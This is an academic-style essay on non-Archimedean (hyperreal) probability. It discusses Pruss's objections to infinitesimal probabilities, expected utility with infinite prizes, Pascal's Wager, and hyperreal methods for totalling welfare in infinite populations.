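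NAP seems to exclude the example, because it does not allow infinite ratios between the probabilities of single outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are pairs such as (heads, 7) and (tails, 7). The first should have probability 2^−8 and the second 1/(2α), so their ratio is infinite and no NAP function on the pairs can have these values. If each pair (heads, n) has weight 2^−n and each pair (tails, n) has weight 1, the ratios are real, but the coin is no longer fair. The weights for heads add up to almost 1 and those for tails to an infinite number, so heads has an infinitesimal probability.

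However, a richer sample space avoids this restriction. Suppose both methods always run, and the coin only decides which of the two numbers the observer hears. Each outcome is then a triple of the coin's result, the number i from the first method and the number j from the lottery. Each triple has the weight 2^−i, which is a positive real number, and the samples let i and j both run from 1 to n. The coin is then exactly fair, each j has probability 1/α, and each i has probability 2^−i apart from the usual infinitesimal correction. "Heads, and the observer hears 7" and "tails, and the observer hears 7" are both infinite sets of triples, and NAP allows the ratio between the probabilities of two infinite sets to be infinite. NAP can therefore represent Pruss's example, and Bayes's rule leads to the same near-certainty.

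Howson's reply therefore remains the main defence, but it weakens one of the reasons for using infinitesimals. Benci and colleagues introduced them partly so that people could use Bayes's rule after learning which ticket had won. If Howson is right, the rule can be a bad guide in such cases, and the theory does not specify which threshold to use instead. Howson himself doubts that regularity is worth the trouble. Benci and colleagues mention the objection in a footnote and leave it for another occasion. De Finetti's theory has the same problem, since a ticket probability of zero leads to full certainty of heads. Countably additive probabilities avoid it, because they cannot give an event probability 1/2 overall if its probability is nearly 1 given each item on a list of exclusive possibilities that covers every case.

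### Which infinitesimal?

Critics such as Hájek and Easwaran objected that nobody can specify a particular system of hyperreals, since the usual construction depends on an arbitrary ultrafilter. Pruss thinks they are wrong, because logicians have found ways to define such a system. But he argues that the choice of probabilities would still be arbitrary even in a fixed system.

Every finite hyperreal is the sum of its standard part and a remainder that is infinitesimal or zero. Pruss's first theorem uses a map that keeps the standard part and multiplies the remainder by a positive real number c. Applying this map to every probability in a lottery gives a new probability function. With c = 2, each ticket's probability changes from 1/α to 2/α, and that of "any ticket but 7" changes from 1 − 1/α to 1 − 2/α. If the even numbers have probability exactly 1/2, that probability does not change.

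The new function is still regular and finitely additive, and it ranks all events, and all bets with real-valued prizes, in the same order as the old one. The expected value of such a bet is a sum of probabilities, each multiplied by a real number. The map takes the old expected value to the new one and preserves order, so the better bet remains better. With infinite prizes, the ranking can change. Conditional probabilities change by at most infinitesimal amounts, and the probability of ticket 1, given that 1, 2 or 3 wins, is still 1/3. It is therefore hard to see a reason to prefer 1/α to 2/α.

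In NAP, there is a reason to give each ticket a probability of 1/α rather than 2/α. There are α tickets, so probabilities of 2/α would add up to 2. The map also fails to preserve products. If two independent fair lotteries are held, the probability that ticket 7 wins both is 1/α². The map with c = 2 turns this into 2/α², but it also turns the probability of winning each lottery into 2/α, so independence would require 2/α × 2/α, which is 4/α².

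Pruss's second theorem closes this gap. It replaces the map with an automorphism, which rearranges the hyperreals while preserving addition, multiplication and order. He proves that in a sufficiently rich hyperreal field, any given infinitesimal is moved to another by some automorphism that leaves every real number in place. If 1/α moves, the numerosity α moves with it, so the tickets' probabilities still add up to 1 and independent events remain independent. Real-valued probabilities can't be changed in this way, because the only automorphism of the real numbers leaves them all in place.

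NAP4 doesn't exclude the new function either. Applying the automorphism after the Λ-limit gives another operation that obeys the same three rules, and the new probabilities are limits in that sense. Pruss finds the axiom unsatisfying because it lets different probability functions use different limits. Kolmogorov's theory fixes the meaning of "limit" before anyone chooses a probability function.

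The second theorem is less damaging than the first would have been. The two functions now agree on every equation and every comparison between probabilities, and differ only in which elements of the field they assign to which events. A defender of NAP can regard this as a difference in labelling.

Emanuele Bottazzi and Mikhail Katz give another answer in *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes*, arguing that internal models are not underdetermined. Their models are hyperfinite, so the sample space is an internal set with a hypernatural number of members, such as {1, ..., M}. The probability of an internal event is the number of its members divided by M, and no other internal probability function treats all the tickets equally. Pruss's alternative functions are all external, so the transfer principle does not apply to them. *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and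 the applicability of hyperreals* (2020) adds that this dispute is separate from Pruss's earlier charge that infinitesimals are too small.

This answer works once someone has chosen the sample space. A lottery on {1, ..., M + 1} gives each ticket a slightly different probability, but it is a different lottery, with one more ticket. The same answer does not work for NAP's treatment of the de Finetti lottery, whose tickets are the natural numbers. Bottazzi and Katz point out that one can obtain NAP functions from internal models by taking a hyperfinite set that includes all the original outcomes and keeping only the probabilities of ordinary events. For the de Finetti lottery, {1, ..., α} is such a set, but so is {1, ..., 2α}, which gives each ticket probability 1/(2α) instead of 1/α. The description of the lottery does not favour either set, so an arbitrary choice of a hyperfinite set replaces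 the arbitrary choice of an ultrafilter.

Bottazzi and Katz also turn the charge against real-valued probability. Given the Axiom of Choice, the usual measure of length on a circle has many extensions that cover every set of points and respect all rotations, and the symmetry of the spinner does not single one out. This response is fair for complicated sets, but all these extensions assign zero to single points, whereas infinitesimal theories differ even on those. A better defence of NAP is again to rely only on comparisons that hold for a whole family of functions, since neither of Pruss's theorems affects those comparisons.

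## Infinite stakes and infinite populations

Pruss's rescaling of the infinitesimals cannot change how a person ranks bets with real-valued prizes. It can change the ranking when a prize is infinite, as in Pascal's argument for religious belief. Infinite values also arise in ethical theories that add up welfare across an infinite universe.

### Expected utility in the fair lottery

Benci and colleagues write that anyone who adopts NAP can calculate utilities "in the usual way", but they give no worked examples. The natural definition of expected utility follows their continuity axiom. For each finite sample, one multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability conditional on that sample and adds the products. The expected utility of a bet is the Λ-limit of these sums. In the fair lottery with samples {1, ..., n}, each sum is the average payoff of the first n tickets. The lottery calculations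 below illustrate this definition and are not published claims.

Suppose ticket 7 carries a prize of V, a positive real number. The average payoff of the first n tickets is V/n once n reaches 7, so the bet is worth V/α, which is more than nothing but less than any positive real price. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio describe a person with these preferences, Rene, who accepts a free ticket with a $10 prize in a fair infinite lottery but would not pay anything for it. They consider her rational and conclude that her credence in winning is infinitesimal.

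Rene's preferences violate the continuity axiom of standard utility theory. Hájek and Jackson explain in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that, under this axiom, if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C with real-valued probabilities is exactly as good as B. Rene's ticket ranks between nothing and a sure $10. But a gamble that pays $10 with a real probability p is worth either nothing or far more than the ticket. Chen and Rubio therefore allow p to be infinitesimal. Benci and colleagues warn that combining hyperreal probabilities with standard utility theory "may lead to sub-optimal results", and they point to utility theories by Marcus Pivato and Arthur Pedersen that drop the Archimedean property.

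Suppose that ticket n pays n. The first n tickets pay (n + 1)/2 on average, so the bet is worth (α + 1)/2, which is infinite. But every possible payoff is finite, so the holder is certain to receive less than the bet was worth. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) uses hyperreal numbers in general rather than NAP and faces the same problem with the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2^k with probability 1/2^k for every positive whole number k. No finite value would work either, because a version of the gamble that stops after enough coin tosses is worth more. Ord's best guess is that we must give up the rule that a gamble is never worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

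The choice of samples can also decide which of these two bets is better. Suppose both are on offer, and each outcome consists of a ticket number and a value of k. If both numbers run from 1 to n in the samples, the St Petersburg gamble is worth about α, which is more than (α + 1)/2. If k runs only up to log₂ n, the gamble is worth about log₂ α, which is less than (α + 1)/2. Both sets of samples satisfy the NAP axioms.

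If ticket 7 carries a prize of 2α, the bet is worth 2α × 1/α = 2, which is better than a sure payment of 1. If we multiply the tickets' infinitesimal probabilities by 1/4, ticket 7 has probability 1/(4α), and the bet is worth only 1/2, which is worse than the sure payment. Yet the two probability functions agree on every bet whose prizes are real numbers, so a person's choices among such bets cannot show which function is hers.

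NAP excludes this simple rescaling, since the probabilities would add up to only 1/4, but it allows Pruss's automorphisms, which change the numerosity as well. If one of them turns α into 4α, the value of the bet depends on whether the prize changes too. A prize defined as two units for every ticket in the lottery becomes 8α, and the bet is still worth 2. A prize defined independently of the number of tickets stays at 2α, and the bet is worth only 1/2. Arbitrary infinitesimals can therefore determine a choice when the infinite utility is not connected to the probabilities. The value of an afterlife, for example, has no obvious connection to anyone's credences.

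### Betting on odd or even

Benci and colleagues prefer a bet on the odd numbers to a bet on the even numbers, which shows how a whole family of NAP functions can guide a bet. Real-valued probabilities give the two bets equal value, and the subset relation cannot rank them because neither set contains the other. In NAP, with a prize of V, the odd bet is worth either V/α more than the even bet or the same, depending on the ultrafilter.

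This advantage is smaller than any positive real price, and it depends on how the tickets are numbered. If the numbering started from 0, each sample {0, ..., n} would contain at least as many even numbers as odd ones. Someone who cares only about the physical tickets' chances of winning therefore has little reason to follow the advice.

The family is more useful when its members differ by more than an infinitesimal. For example, a bet might pay one euro if the winning number has an odd number of binary digits, an event whose probability lies between about 1/3 and 2/3. Under every function in the family, the bet is worth buying at 30 cents but not at 70 cents. At 50 cents the answer depends on the function, so the agent needs a further rule, as in theories that represent uncertainty by a set of real-valued probability functions. She also needs one for the prize of 2α if the family includes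 both the function that makes it worth 2 and the one that makes it worth 1/2.

### Pascal's Wager

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who gives God's existence a positive probability, however small, should wager for God by living religiously, because the reward is infinite if God exists and everything else at stake is finite. But in the usual arithmetic of ∞, half of ∞ is still ∞. Hájek and Jackson point out that someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God therefore has the same infinite expected utility as someone who wagers outright. So does someone who wagers only if a particular ticket wins a lottery with a million tickets. Pascal's premises therefore do not favour wagering outright over these mixed strategies.

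A hyperreal utility H for salvation solves this problem, because the coin toss is then worth about H/2, which is less than H. But the same number system gives the sceptic a new reply. She can't give God's existence probability zero without violating regularity, assuming that God's existence is possible. She can give it an infinitesimal probability, and the product of an infinitesimal and an infinite number can have any size. With a credence of 1/α, for example:

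| Utility of salvation | Expected reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| α² | α | The reward outweighs any finite cost |
| 5α | 5 | The reward outweighs costs below 5 |
| √α | 1/√α | Any positive real cost outweighs the reward |

In *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal's Wager?*, Wenmackers (2018) concludes that infinitesimal probabilities do neutralize the infinite utility if they are small enough. She asks that any decision theory for such cases satisfy a "harmony" condition, which allows it to combine infinite utilities with infinitesimal probabilities. The hyperreals meet this condition because every infinite hyperreal has an infinitesimal reciprocal and every nonzero infinitesimal has an infinite one. The outcome then depends on the exact utility and probability, as it does in versions of the Wager with a very large finite reward, whereas Pascal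 wanted an argument that worked for every positive credence.

According to Wenmackers, Pascal anticipated infinitesimal probabilities and rejected them for reasons that are not entirely clear. Hájek and Jackson quote a passage in which he considers a game with "an infinity of chances", only one of them favourable, and still recommends playing if the prize is an infinity of infinitely happy life. On the hyperreal account, this advice is right for some infinite prizes and wrong for others. Pascal also wrote that adding one to infinity adds nothing. This is false of every hyperreal number, so the repaired argument departs from his view of salvation.

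It is less clear how anyone could come to have an infinitesimal credence in God. Chen and Rubio imagine Blaise, who has a ticket to salvation that he would not sell at any price. After getting a lot of evidence that the ticket is fake, he would sell it but still not give it away. They infer that his credence that the ticket is genuine has become infinitesimal. But if that credence started at an ordinary value such as 1/10, accumulating ordinary evidence would not make it infinitesimal by Bayes's rule, because the evidence would have to be infinitely more probable given a fake ticket than given a genuine one.

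The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions another possible ground, that there are infinitely many possible gods. NAP could model them as a fair lottery in which each god has probability 1/α. If, for example, each god gives a reward of H to its own followers and nothing to anyone else, following any one god is worth H/α. Expected utility may then favour choosing some god, but it gives no reason to prefer Pascal's.

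Chen and Rubio study a smaller version of this problem with John Conway's surreal numbers, which include the real numbers as well as infinite and infinitesimal ones. In one case, Zeus gives his followers an infinite reward, while Apollo gives atheists a reward that is infinitely greater. An agent with credence 0.5 in Zeus and 0.1 in Apollo should be an atheist. If her credence in Apollo is instead the reciprocal of his reward, that reward adds only 1 to the expected utility of atheism, and she should worship Zeus. Her choice therefore depends on exactly how small her credence in Apollo is.

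Infinite utilities can also represent preferences that finite ones cannot. In Chen and Rubio's example, Theresa has credence 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra, each of whom offers his followers the same infinite reward. No amount of money could persuade her to switch to Ra. If salvation had finite utility, some sum would be enough. However, Chen and Rubio concede that a bribe could work in their theory too if the difference between her credences were a small enough infinitesimal.

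Chen and Rubio cite the first four NAP axioms to support the use of infinitesimal credences, but their theory covers only finitely many states and does not use the Λ-limit. Pruss objects to infinitesimal probabilities but not to infinite numbers as such. In *How Infinitely Valuable Could a Person Be?*, Durham and Pruss use hyperreal values to model the idea that all persons are extremely and roughly equally valuable.

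### Adding up the welfare of infinitely many people

Theories that judge a world by its total welfare have trouble with infinite populations. A finite gain does not change a total of ∞, and if happiness and misery are both infinite, the total is undefined. Bostrom argued in *Infinite Ethics* (2011) that such theories then seem to imply that nothing anyone does makes an ethical difference. Hyperreal totals are one proposed remedy, which *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* attributes to Bostrom. Ord develops the idea in *Evaluating the Infinite*, mostly for welfare spread over time or space. Schmied, in *A personal update on infinite ethics*, finds Ord's version more convincing than earlier attempts.

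NAP's infinite sum can also be used to total the welfare of an infinite population. If the people in a world are numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on, their total welfare is the Λ-limit of the sums over finite samples of people. The average is this total divided by α. The table illustrates the method with the samples {1, ..., m!}, for which the fractions are exact.

| Welfare of persons 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | Total | Average |
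|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | α | 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, ... | 2α | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, ... | α − 1 | 1 − 1/α |
| 1 at every second place, otherwise 0 | α/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 at every fourth place, otherwise 0 | α/4 | 1/4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | α(α + 1)/2 | (α + 1)/2 |

A benefit to one person raises the total by exactly that amount, because it counts in every sample that includes her. The totals therefore satisfy the strong Pareto principle, by which a world is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. If finitely many people swap welfare levels, the total stays the same, because every sample that includes all of them has the same sum as before.

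Renumbering infinitely many people can change their total welfare. A world with a happy person at every second place and a world with one at every fourth place both contain infinitely many people with welfare 1 and infinitely many with welfare 0. Renumbering the people can turn the first world into the second without making anyone better or worse off, yet the total falls from α/2 to α/4.

Ord cites a 1998 result by Luc Lauwers that no other method of ranking can avoid this conflict while still counting every benefit. For example, suppose that people with even numbers have welfare 1 and everyone else has 0, and that person 1 is then raised from 0 to 1. By the Pareto principle, the new world is better. But both worlds have infinitely many people at each level, so renumbering the people turns one world into the other, and a ranking that ignores people's identities must treat the two as equally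 good. The argument about rotating a circle by one radian has the same structure. An infinite set can be matched one-to-one with a proper part of itself, so no method can both treat matched sets as equal and count the missing member.

### Totals that depend on the ultrafilter

Some rankings also depend on the ultrafilter. Ord's example is the series 1, −2, 3, −4, .... With the samples {1, ..., n}, the total is (α + 1)/2 if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd numbers, and −α/2 if it contains the set of even numbers. A world with these levels of welfare is therefore either infinitely better or infinitely worse than one in which everyone has welfare 0. The samples {1, ..., m!} would settle the ranking, but only because from m = 2 onwards they stop just after a person with negative welfare. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) mentions that Ord's solution creates a new problem,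 the underdetermined choice of ultrafilter.

Ord accepts only comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter, just as Benci and colleagues rely on results that hold across a whole family of NAP functions. For welfare over time, this gives the same ranking as the older overtaking criterion, which ranks one future above another if its running total of welfare is higher at every time after some point. The hyperreal numbers also give the size of the difference, which one needs when weighing uncertain prospects, but they do not rank any further pairs unless someone chooses a particular ultrafilter.

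This limitation extends beyond hyperreals. Ord reports results by William Zame (2007), Lauwers (2010) and Ram Dubey (2011) on rankings that satisfy the strong Pareto principle and ignore finite rearrangements. Every such ranking either leaves some pairs of futures unranked or depends on the Axiom of Choice, so an ethicist cannot explicitly state a complete ranking of this kind, whichever numbers she uses.

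Pivato (2014), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, proves a theorem that supports adding up welfare in the first place. It applies to rankings that ignore which positions the outcomes occupy and are separable, so that positions where two options agree do not affect their comparison. Every such ranking has an additive representation, meaning that one can assign utilities, possibly non-Archimedean, whose sums determine the ranking of any two options that differ in finitely many positions. Benci and colleagues describe his construction of utilities as very similar to that of NAP models, though he developed it separately.

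### A fair lottery over people

NAP allows the total welfare divided by α to be read as the expected welfare of a person picked by a fair infinite lottery. Someone who had to choose between two worlds without knowing which person she would be could compare them by this number. The calculation is the same as for lottery tickets, so if person n has welfare n, the average welfare equals the expected payoff of a bet in which ticket n pays n.

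In an infinite population, the ordinary average is higher if everyone has welfare 2 than if everyone has welfare 1. But as Ord notes, it doesn't change if one person's welfare falls from 1 to 0, because the limit of the average is still 1. The NAP average falls from 1 to 1 − 1/α, so someone choosing behind this veil still has a reason to prefer the world without the loss.

The method works best when both worlds contain the same people. Ord points out that inserting a zero at the start of 1, 2, 3, ... and moving every other term back one place lowers the total by α. If the terms are people's welfare levels, adding one person with welfare 0 would make the world infinitely worse. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers' reply to Williamson suggests a similar repair, which is to keep a single sample space and add the newcomer to the samples without renumbering anyone. The total then does not change. But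 if two worlds have no people in common, nothing determines how to match their numberings, and different choices can reverse the ranking.

Ord adds up the welfare inside a sphere that grows until it covers all of space, rather than numbering people. If 99 per cent of the people on every planet are happy in one universe and 1 per cent in another, the first is infinitely better by this method, even though the happy people in the two universes can be paired off one to one. Ord says he cannot see how to apply the method to a bare set of people.

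The sphere needs a centre, however, and Ord acknowledges that physical space seems to have none. The choice of centre can even affect whether a world is good or bad. Suppose people live at whole-number positions along an endless line, with welfare 1 to the right of position 0, −1 to its left, and 0 at position 0. If we add up welfare over intervals that grow equally in both directions from position 0, the total is 0. If the intervals are centred on position 5, the total settles at 10, and if they are centred on position −5, it settles at −10.
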